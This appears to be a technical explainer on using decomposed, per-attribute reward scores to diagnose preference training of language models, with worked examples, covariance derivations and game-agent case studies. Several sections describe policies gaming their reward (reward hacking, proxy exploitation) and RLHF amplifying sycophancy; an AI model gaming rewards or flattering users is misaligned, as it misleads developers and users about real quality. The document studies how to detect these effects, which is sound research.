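# Decomposed multi-attribute rewards as diagnostics during preference training

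## Reward scores and training curves

With a decomposed reward, developers of language models record a separate score for each attribute of a response, such as helpfulness, safety or verbosity, alongside the single number that training maximizes. They use it in preference training, the stage in which a model that already follows instructions learns which answers people prefer. When they plot each score against training time, they can see one attribute getting worse while the single number still goes up. They also hope to see when the model has begun to collect reward without answering any better, but this is harder to tell from the same plot because training pushes the model to raise the plotted scores.

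### The training loop

Most preference training derives from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. They then collect people's judgments of responses and train a reward model, which scores responses, to reproduce those judgments. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

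The judgments usually take the form of comparisons. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern in 2022, people ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The reward model gives every response a number r, and its training fits those numbers to the pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

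If response A scores one point higher than response B, there is a 73 percent chance that people pick A. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88 percent. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a raw score of 3 means nothing on its own. A curve of raw scores is useful only for showing how scores change on a fixed set of prompts.

Developers can also skip the comparisons and have another language model, the judge, grade each response against a rubric, a list of written criteria for that prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give each criterion a weight, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria met and the undesirable criteria avoided, divided by the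 total weight of all the criteria, with minus signs ignored in both totals. For example, a medical question might have three criteria: naming the right drug (weight 5), advising a visit to a doctor if symptoms last (weight 3) and recommending an unsafe dose (weight −2). A response that names the right drug, omits the advice to see a doctor and doesn't recommend an unsafe dose earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

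Whichever way the reward comes about, the training loop is the same:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model or judge scores each response.
3. An algorithm adjusts the policy's internal weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The updated policy writes responses to the next batch, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

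Nothing in these four steps stops the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point, and maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, the training program takes each response the policy generates, subtracts its log probability under a frozen copy of the starting model from its log probability under the policy, and averages the differences. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the policy often generates responses that the starting model would almost never generate. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less it can change to increase reward. Lambert notes that researchers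 also monitor the KL value during training, since a very large one can indicate a bug or a broken model.

Most recent experiments in this area use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, often between four and sixteen, and the reward model or judge scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which is positive if the response scored above the mean and negative if it scored below. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response according to that advantage, with a limit on how far a single update can move the policy.

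### Component scores and their total

A component score is the score for one attribute or criterion, whatever produces it. The total reward is usually a weighted sum of component scores:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A component curve is the average of one component score over many responses, plotted against training steps.

A single reward model can produce component scores through several output layers, called heads, each scoring one attribute. The heads share the network beneath them, so a flaw in that network can distort several curves at once. Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each attribute, which takes more computing but removes the shared network, though not necessarily the shared training data. They can also use a judge's verdicts on written criteria, which let anyone read the criterion behind each score. But rubrics such as those of Mahmoud and colleagues differ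 from prompt to prompt, so developers can't follow a single criterion through a whole run. Someone has to sort the criteria into groups such as completeness or accuracy before plotting a curve. Where an attribute is easy to check, as length is, a few lines of code can compute the score instead.

Plotting the reward components next to the total is routine. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, plots the mean of each component and the mean total against training steps for coding, tool-use and agent tasks. Its curves are exponential moving averages, which blend each new value with earlier ones. This smoothing makes trends easier to see but can hide brief dips.

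Developers can learn more from the separate scores than the policy does under ordinary GRPO, which adds the components together and computes advantages from the total. The separate scores therefore affect the policy only through their sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows what this loses, using a group of two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1; if the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so passing both tests is reinforced no more strongly than passing one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that replacing one response's component scores with any others that have the same weighted sum leaves the GRPO advantage unchanged. Both papers address this by normalizing each component within the group before adding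 the components together.

### Reading a log for regressions

A regression is a real fall in some attribute of the policy's responses between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and a later one. A hypothetical run has three component scores, each between 0 and 1, weighted 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for concision.

| Training step | Helpfulness | Safety | Concision | Total reward |
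|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The total climbs at every checkpoint, quickly at first and then more slowly, as it tends to in a healthy run. Meanwhile, safety drops from 0.90 to 0.74. Because of safety's weight, this drop lowers the total by only about 0.05, while helpfulness adds 0.15 and concision about 0.06. Nobody could infer the drop from the last column, because a policy with 0.70 for helpfulness, 0.90 for safety and 0.73 for concision would also have a total of 0.77. Most developers would much rather release that policy.

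Liu and colleagues published a training log that shows this pattern. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics for 500 steps with two rewards: one point for a correct answer and one for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, the length score rose nearly to its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dipped as it rose. Correctness then recovered, but began to slip again after roughly step 400. Tests on separate problems also showed accuracy falling as responses got shorter, at least on hard problems. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5 to 10.8 percent, and accuracy fell from 29.8 to 23.1 percent. On the easier AMC problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.0 to 64.5 percent.

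The two rewards had equal weight in that run, and the policy still improved on the easier one first. With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 and then to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong AIME responses under GRPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. A weight sets how much a component counts in the sum, but how far the policy moves on that component also depends on how hard the reward is to earn. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) similarly warns that rewards for correct formatting can saturate early in training and drown out a more informative reward such as accuracy.

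A component curve can hide problems just as the total can, because it is also a summary. In the mathematics log, the longest response in each batch grew sharply after about step 400 of the GRPO run, yet the length score stayed close to perfect. A pass-or-fail score treats a response that exceeds the limit by ten tokens the same as one that exceeds it by thousands, and a few failures barely change the average. The researchers noticed the growth because they had also logged the maximum length.

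### When the scores are wrong

So far, each component score has measured the attribute it is named after. The other use of component curves is to spot proxy exploitation, also called reward hacking, where the policy raises its measured reward without improving what the reward stands for, or while making it worse. Suppose the developers of the invented run add a held-out evaluator, a second judge that scores checkpoints but supplies no reward. It grades the same responses on the same three attributes.

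| Training step | Helpfulness, held-out | Safety, held-out | Concision, held-out | Total, same weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

This contradicts all three of the original curves. Between the first and last checkpoints, helpfulness and concision fell instead of rising, and safety held steady instead of falling. The helpfulness score might reward a confident tone, and the policy may have become more confident without being right more often. The concision score might count sentences, so the policy may have learned to write fewer, longer ones. The safety score might penalize any mention of medication, including correct doses. In that case, a developer who looked only at the first table and raised the weight on safety to correct the apparent decline would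 have trained the policy to stop naming medicines.

Proxy exploitation is harder to spot than a regression because training optimizes the same score that developers monitor. Training pushes component scores up, so a fall in one is some reason to take it seriously, though not proof. A rising score is what training is meant to produce, but the score would rise just the same if the policy had found a flaw in the scorer. Breaking the total into ten components gives the developer ten scores to monitor, and training pushes on all of them. Lambert connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Researchers use the term overoptimization when quality peaks and then declines while measured reward keeps climbing. They can chart this exactly only in experiments where they know the true score.

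In some cases, reward curves need to be checked against a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the policy every 20 training steps on prompts unlike those in training. Both the training judge, which supplies the reward, and a stronger judge from a different model family grade each response. The paper treats a widening gap between the two judges' curves as the sign of exploitation, rather than the gap at any one moment, because a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove a divergence. This reasoning holds for fixed biases, but some biases are not fixed. If one judge favors long answers and the policy's answers get longer during training, the curves will separate even if quality stays the same, so it is useful to read some of the responses on which the judges disagree.

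Real runs show such divergences. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, training reward rose sharply, while the reward from a panel of three stronger models improved much less and then leveled off. The training judge's curve could not show when to stop, because it peaked at or near the last checkpoint. The researchers treat the panel as a better reference, not as the truth, which seems right for any held-out evaluator.

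A held-out evaluator that resembles the training judge is likely to miss the same problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical consultation training in which the policy's usual score improved and the damage appeared only on criteria the researchers had kept out of training. Scores from a judge in the same model family as the training judge also fell, but less than scores from judges in other families.

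Some developers respond to exploitation by adding components to the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites DR Tulu, a model for long research questions. The model's developers keep generating negative criteria during training to penalize each exploit they detect. This can stop an exploit quickly, but the policy also trains against each new criterion once it joins the rubric, so that criterion's curve needs the same outside check as the others.

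## What the mathematics says about component curves

In an idealized version of preference training, an attribute rises if the policy's higher-scoring responses tend to have more of it and falls if they tend to have less. An attribute may therefore not rise even if the reward gives it a positive weight, and it can change even if the reward leaves it out.

### The covariance rule

In practice, training maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty through many small changes to a neural network. The idealized version ignores the network and lets training assign any probability to any response. For each prompt, the best policy is then

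π_β(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βR(y)) / Z(β)

Here y is a response, π₀ is the starting policy, R is the total reward, and Z(β) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the previous section β was the coefficient of the KL penalty, but here that coefficient is 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimization. At β = 0 the policy is π₀.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. For any policy μ, the average reward minus the penalty equals

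(1/β) log Z(β) − (1/β) KL(μ ‖ π_β).

Only the second term depends on μ, and it is zero only when μ = π_β. Physicists call π_β the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) says it appeared in control theory in the 2000s and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Now let A be any number that describes a response, such as its length or the share of its claims that are true. The average of A changes with β as follows:

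1. The log probability of a response is log π₀(y) + βR(y) − log Z(β).
2. As β increases, βR(y) grows at the rate R(y), and log Z(β) grows at a rate equal to the policy's average reward. The response's log probability therefore changes at the rate R(y) minus the average reward.
3. Multiplying that rate by the response's probability gives the change in its probability. Multiplying again by A and adding up over all responses gives

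d/dβ average(A) = average(A × R) − average(A) × average(R) = Cov(A, R).

The covariance is positive if responses with more of A tend to earn above-average reward, and negative if they tend to earn less. It is taken over the policy's responses at the current β, so it changes as the policy changes. With many prompts, one has to compute it within each prompt and then average, because pooling all the responses can give the wrong sign. For example, if hard questions draw long answers and low rewards, length and reward can covary negatively across the pool even if longer answers to each question earn more. Training would then make answers longer, despite the negative pooled covariance.

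Nothing in the rule depends on whether anyone logs A. If A is one of the reward's components, its own weight matters, but only in part:

Cov(sᵢ, R) = wᵢ Var(sᵢ) + the sum of wⱼ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) over the other components.

The safety score in the invented training log fell despite having a weight of 0.3. This happens when the more helpful and more concise responses are also less safe, by enough to outweigh 0.3 times the variance of safety. In the idealized setting, the total reward cannot fall, however bad the responses get, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence from the starting model grows at the rate β × Var(R), so it cannot fall either.

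### An example with four responses

Suppose the starting policy gives four responses to a prompt with equal probability. The developers record scores for completeness and safety and train on their sum, but they don't score accuracy.

| Response | Completeness | Safety | Accuracy (not logged) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

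Response 1 covers every part of the question but gets something wrong. For accuracy, the average of the products with the total is (0 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, and the product of the averages is 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875, so the covariance is −0.375. The same calculation gives 1.25 for completeness and 0 for safety, which never varies. Completeness should therefore rise, safety should stay put and accuracy should fall. The formula for π_β gives the exact values:

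| β | Completeness | Safety | Total reward | Accuracy (not logged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 1.00 | 3.84 | 0.14 |

A developer watching this run would see completeness rise and safety stay at its maximum. But by β = 1, the policy gives the inaccurate response 64 percent of the time, and accuracy has fallen by more than half. Because both logged scores are correct, a better judge of completeness and safety would not reveal this drop, and someone would have to score accuracy to detect it.

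An attribute can also improve without being rewarded. If response 4 were the inaccurate one instead of response 1, the covariance would be +0.375, and accuracy would rise to 0.97 at β = 1.

### When the direction changes

A covariance measured at the start of training can mislead about where training ends up. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest score by a narrow margin. Suppose the starting policy gives each of the two better responses 49 percent of the time and the worst one 2 percent of the time. Quality and reward then covary positively, because the covariance depends mostly on the two common responses, and the better of those has the higher reward. Average quality rises from 0.74 to about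 0.86 at β = 30, then falls to about 0.55 by β = 200 as the policy shifts toward the rare response. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states more generally that the measured reward rises while the true value stalls or falls wherever the measured reward's covariance is positive and the true value's is zero or negative.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the same effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If a share p of the starting policy's responses to a prompt are sycophantic, the share changes by exactly

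p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(β),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βR) among the sycophantic and the corrective responses. Exponentials put most of the weight on the highest rewards. At large β, a few sycophantic responses with very high rewards can therefore outweigh the corrections, even if corrections earn more on average.

To check the predicted direction, they wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then sampled several responses per prompt from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses scored higher and fell on the others. This selection only approximates training, so the result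 supports the mechanism but doesn't show how well the mechanism predicts a training run.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested it in training runs. They continued training six separately trained policies of 1.7 billion parameters, once with each of eight edited reward models and once with an unedited control, for 54 runs in all. The edits raised or lowered the reward for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before the runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy. They forecast that each feature would change, relative to the control, in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward.

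They set aside two of the edits because many responses grew to the length limit. The other six gave 24 combinations of edit and feature. In 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 forecasts had the right direction after 200 steps. The covariances also explained 82 percent of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length. A rival forecast, based on how much the reward model's score drops when a feature is deleted from a response, explained 50 percent.

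Most of the difference came from length, where prices explained 7 percent of the change and covariances 84 percent. No edit targeted length. The researchers attribute the change to longer responses having more formatting, so that an edit favoring headers also raised the reward of long responses. A developer who looked only at the attributes the edit rewards would have missed this effect.

In the same study, the features moved only about 41 to 49 times their covariance in 200 steps, whereas the ideal solution under the researchers' penalty would imply 200 times. The forecasts also became unreliable sooner for the gap between the training reward and the scores of stronger reward models. They ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on that gap over steps 20 to 30, but by step 200 the observed ranking had largely reversed. When the researchers swapped in three better reward models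 instead of planting edits, the ranking held. Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing the covariances at later checkpoints. That seems right, though the evidence comes from a single small model and mostly from features that simple rules can detect.

### One total, many decompositions

Training depends only on the total reward, which can be split into components in many ways. If R = s₁ + s₂, then R = (s₁ + h) + (s₂ − h) for any quantity h. Moving h from one component to the other doesn't change any response's total, so it doesn't change the policy under π_β or ordinary GRPO, but it can make the two component curves look completely different.

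In the four-response example, h can be accuracy. Subtracting it from completeness and adding it to safety gives this:

| Component | Scores of responses 1 to 4 | Average at β = 0 | Average at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.50 | 2.49 |
| Safety | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completeness − accuracy | 3, 1, 0, −1 | 0.75 | 2.14 |
| Safety + accuracy | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 | 1.36 |

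The first two components show a healthy run. The last two describe the same run and add up to the same total as the first two for every response, but one of them drops by more than a fifth. A developer who had named that component "reliability" would have stopped to investigate.

The ambiguity arises in ordinary reward design, even though the regrouped components look artificial. For example, a helpfulness reward might favor long answers while a separate verbosity penalty partly offsets this. Shifting part of the length effect from one to the other changes only their two curves. If a reward model with several heads is trained only on overall preferences, the data constrain only the sum of the heads, which can be divided among them in many ways. Separate labels for each attribute reduce the ambiguity because each head must then match its own labels. The same issue affects decomposed value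 functions, which predict the future reward from each component separately.

If a rubric has three differently worded criteria for clear organization, each with weight 1, organization has a total weight of 3. Better organization then appears as three rising curves, which look like three separate improvements. This duplication also weakens the method in *Rubric Dropout*, which removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on any single criterion. If each criterion independently has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three versions disappear together only 12.5 percent of the time. The paper therefore proposes a variant that removes similar criteria as a group.

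### Why a heavy weight can have no effect

A weight multiplies the differences between responses' scores on a component, so it has no effect when those scores are all the same. Safety is 1 for all four responses in the example, so raising its weight from 1 to 100 would add 99 to every total and change no probability. In the covariance rule, the size of Cov(sᵢ, R) can't exceed the standard deviation of sᵢ times the standard deviation of R, so it is zero when every response has the same sᵢ.

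For GRPO, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives how much each component contributes to the advantage once all components are on a common scale. The effective weight is

wᵢ × σᵢ / σ_R,

where σᵢ and σ_R are the standard deviations of the component and of the total within a group of responses. Suppose a safety score has weight 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while a style score has weight 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are uncorrelated, their effective weights are about 0.1 and 1.0. Style has ten times the influence with a fifth of the nominal weight. For the same reason, weights mean little without the units of the scores. A score that runs from 0 to 10 has ten times the spread of the same score on a scale from 0 to 1.

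Pass-or-fail scores lose their spread when nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. If each response passes with probability p, the chance that all G responses in a group get the same result is p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes. With groups of eight, this is under 1 percent at a pass rate of 50 percent, but 66 percent at a pass rate of 95 percent and 92 percent at a pass rate of 99 percent. When all responses in a group get the same result, the component has no influence on the update, whatever its weight. The formula is symmetric, so the chance is also 92 percent for a criterion that only 1 percent of responses meet. A curve stuck near zero may therefore mean that the policy almost never generates a response worth reinforcing. A component whose curve is close to its maximum may still need its weight, because it will influence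 updates again if the policy starts to fail it more often.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, BLEURT for accuracy and jReadability for ease of reading. Readability varied more within groups, so GRPO favored it. With Llama-3.2-3B, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the policy returned an easier English sentence with no Japanese and earned 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, as an outside judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time.

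When the researchers divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, BLEURT ended at 0.66 and readability at 0.69, and the judge preferred the resulting translations 68.8 percent of the time. But a fall in one component didn't always mean worse translations overall. With another model, Sarashina, GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.62, yet the judge still preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 66 percent of the time.

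### What normalization does to the components

Ordinary GRPO loses information when it turns totals into advantages. In Liu and colleagues' example from the previous section, two responses are each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. The totals can form six possible pairs, but these produce only two kinds of update. Unequal totals always become −0.71 and +0.71, and equal totals become zero.

GDPO computes a normalized advantage for each reward and adds the results. If one response fails both tests and the other passes both, the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41, twice as large as when the better response passes only one. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would also separate these two cases, but it worked badly when the researchers tried it. In tool-calling runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the policy trained this way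 never learned the required format, whereas GRPO reached 76 percent correct formatting and GDPO 81 percent.

GDPO doesn't recover all the signal that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues mention three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately but not of the sum. The same cancellation happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have a constant sum. GDPO can tell such responses apart only if the weights are unequal or there are at least three rewards with different spreads.

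Because GDPO normalizes each component separately, the choice of components also affects training. In the four-response example, response 1, which is complete but inaccurate, gets an advantage of +1.34 before the final rescaling when the components are completeness and safety, and −0.21 with the regrouped components. The total rewards are identical, but training would reinforce the response in the first case and slightly discourage it in the second. A poor decomposition only misleads the people reading the curves under ordinary GRPO, but under GDPO it can also change what the policy learns.

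Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If a judge's scores for one criterion differ by only 0.001 within a group, GDPO stretches them to the same spread as scores that differ by 0.5. This helps if the small differences are real, but if they are noise, the noise affects the update as much as real differences would. The batch-level step can amplify the advantages further. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calculates that, with a single reward, this step multiplies them by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number with any spread. If only a quarter of the groups have any spread, their advantages double.

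Some developers instead make an easy reward conditional on a harder one. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and gave the length reward only to responses that were also correct. With GDPO, replacing the ordinary length reward with this conditional one raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The conditional reward's curve no longer measures length alone. It can fall because responses get longer or because fewer are correct, so developers need to log response length as well.

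### Attributes left out of the reward

The worry about unrewarded attributes predates language models. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If working on one task makes it harder to work on another, a strong bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer may then do better with a weak bonus or a fixed wage. One of their examples was paying teachers by student test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect creative thinking. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward to writing such a contract, since neither captures everything the designer wants.

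Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this concern into a theorem about an optimizer whose reward covers only some of the attributes that people value. Their model assumes that:

- people's utility increases with every attribute;
- the reward, or proxy, increases with every attribute it includes, but leaves out at least one;
- a limit on resources restricts which combinations of attributes are possible, and more of any attribute always uses up more of the resources;
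- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the optimizer pushes the proxy as high as it can go, or without limit if it has no maximum.

They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the optimizer could reduce it further to get more of a rewarded attribute. This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable.

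Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing such a proxy is disastrous. It requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. If so, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any proxy of this kind eventually brings utility down to or below any given level, however low. The guarantee doesn't hold without compactness. One sufficient condition is diminishing returns, where the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows, together with some restrictions on the form of the utility and the limit.

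Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As it shifts resources toward the proxy, the scores can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility peaks at 20. The proxy keeps rising until the scores are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

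Not all of the theorem's assumptions hold in preference training. The assumption that the reward omits some attributes holds for rubrics, since no rubric covers everything people want from a response. It is less clear-cut for a reward model trained on overall preferences, which may pick up some qualities that nobody listed. Attributes such as accuracy can also fall far enough to make a model useless, as the theorem requires. But a pass-or-fail criterion doesn't keep increasing with its attribute, so once the policy meets it, sacrificing something else brings no further gain on that criterion. A flawed score may not track its attribute at all. The theorem doesn't cover that problem because it assumes that the rewarded attributes are real.

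The assumption about resources holds only in part. Under a length limit, more explanation can leave less room for caveats. But early in training, most policies are far from the limit of what they could do, so several qualities can improve together. The theorem also requires some way to trade an omitted attribute for a rewarded one. No such trade exists in the version of the four-response example where response 4 is the inaccurate one, because the most complete response is also accurate.

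The KL penalty and the limited number of steps also stop the policy well before it reaches the proxy's maximum. In the original four-response example, accuracy approaches zero only as β grows without limit. The theorem therefore gives developers reason to expect problems from long training on an incomplete reward, but they can't use it to predict whether a particular attribute will get worse in a particular run. To find that out, they have to score the attribute on a sample of responses and compute its covariance with the reward.

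Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, people keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement if the updates come often enough and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. In the second, the optimizer has to keep the omitted attributes constant. The KL penalty also restricts the optimizer, but it limits how far the probabilities of responses move, regardless of which attributes change as a result.

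Shapira and colleagues derive a more targeted correction for a single unwanted behavior. Subtracting (1/β) log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response that shows the behavior stops it from becoming more common, and keeps the policy as close as possible to the one training would otherwise produce. In the four-response example at β = 1, the correction subtracts 1.69 from the reward of the inaccurate response. Accuracy then stays at 0.75, and completeness reaches 1.93 instead of 2.49. The correction requires a detector for inaccurate responses during training, and the policy would then be training against that detector too.

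## Reward decomposition in games and control

Researchers were splitting rewards into parts long before anyone trained language models on preferences. They worked on games and simulated robots, where the reward is usually a sum of terms that a programmer wrote, such as points for eating a fruit and a penalty for crashing. At first they split the sum to build agents out of simpler pieces and to speed up training. From about 2018, they also used the separate terms to explain an agent's choices and to find out why training had gone wrong.

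### Values and component values

An action in a game can affect rewards many steps later. A spacecraft that fires its engine uses fuel immediately and may avoid a crash several seconds afterward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms therefore estimate a value function, which predicts total future reward. One common kind, the Q-function, gives the value of taking action a in situation s and following a particular policy from then on:

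Q(s, a) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually just below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Each reward component has its own Q-function, Qᵢ, which adds up only that component's rewards. Because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages,

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a).

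This holds for any policy, good or bad, but only if all the component values describe the same policy.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) divided an agent into subagents whose rewards add up to the agent's total reward. Each subagent learns its own Q-values from its own reward function. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each possible action and picks the action with the highest sum. In some tasks, a subagent can ignore most of the situation, which makes its learning problem much smaller.

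The agent reaches the best overall policy when its subagents learn with an algorithm called Sarsa, because each subagent learns the value of the actions the whole agent actually takes. With Q-learning, the overall policy is worse because each subagent assumes that it will choose the next action itself.

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) decomposed the reward mainly to speed up learning. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward component. The full game has on the order of 10⁷⁷ possible situations, but each of the agent's roughly 1,800 small value functions had to cover only about 1,000. From random starting points, the agent scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for a human player and 2,251 for the best earlier method. The agent also had a lot of built-in knowledge about the game, so decomposing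 the reward doesn't account for the whole gain.

The separate values also helped explain a failure. An early version of the agent improved to about 10,000 points and then got worse. The researchers examined its games and found that it struggled to finish levels. Once only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts far outweighed the values for eating. The problem grew as the agent learned more about ghosts. The researchers fixed it by rescaling the point-scoring values to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10.

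### When each component has its own policy

Van Seijen's team knew that adding up each component's own best value doesn't generally lead to the best policy, but they accepted this because such values are easier to learn. In Ms. Pac-Man they avoided the mismatch by calculating every component's value for an agent that moves at random. Those values add up correctly to the random agent's total value. The random agent plays much worse than the final agent, but choosing the action with the highest sum still worked well.

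The mismatch matters more when people use the values as explanations. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, studied it in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15. Reaching the treasure ends the game. They trained an agent with the hybrid reward architecture, which values each component under its own best policy. When the agent reached the square directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall until time ran out.

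Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the gold reward would arrive ten steps after the agent bumps into the wall.

| Action | Treasure value | Gold value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step onto the treasure | 15.00 | 0.00 | 15.00 |
| Bump into the wall | 14.85 | 9.04 | 23.89 |

The treasure component's prediction is based on the agent taking the treasure after it bumps into the wall, and the gold component's prediction is based on it going for the gold. Each prediction is right for an agent that pursues only that reward, but no agent can do both on the next move. After the bump, the agent faces the same choice, so it bumps into the wall again and never gets either reward.

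With positive weights, this error can only push the sum above the true optimum, because a component's value under its own best policy is at least as high as its value under any shared policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited training. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this problem the "illusion of control" and remedies it by calculating each component's value using actions sampled from the arbitrator's policy.

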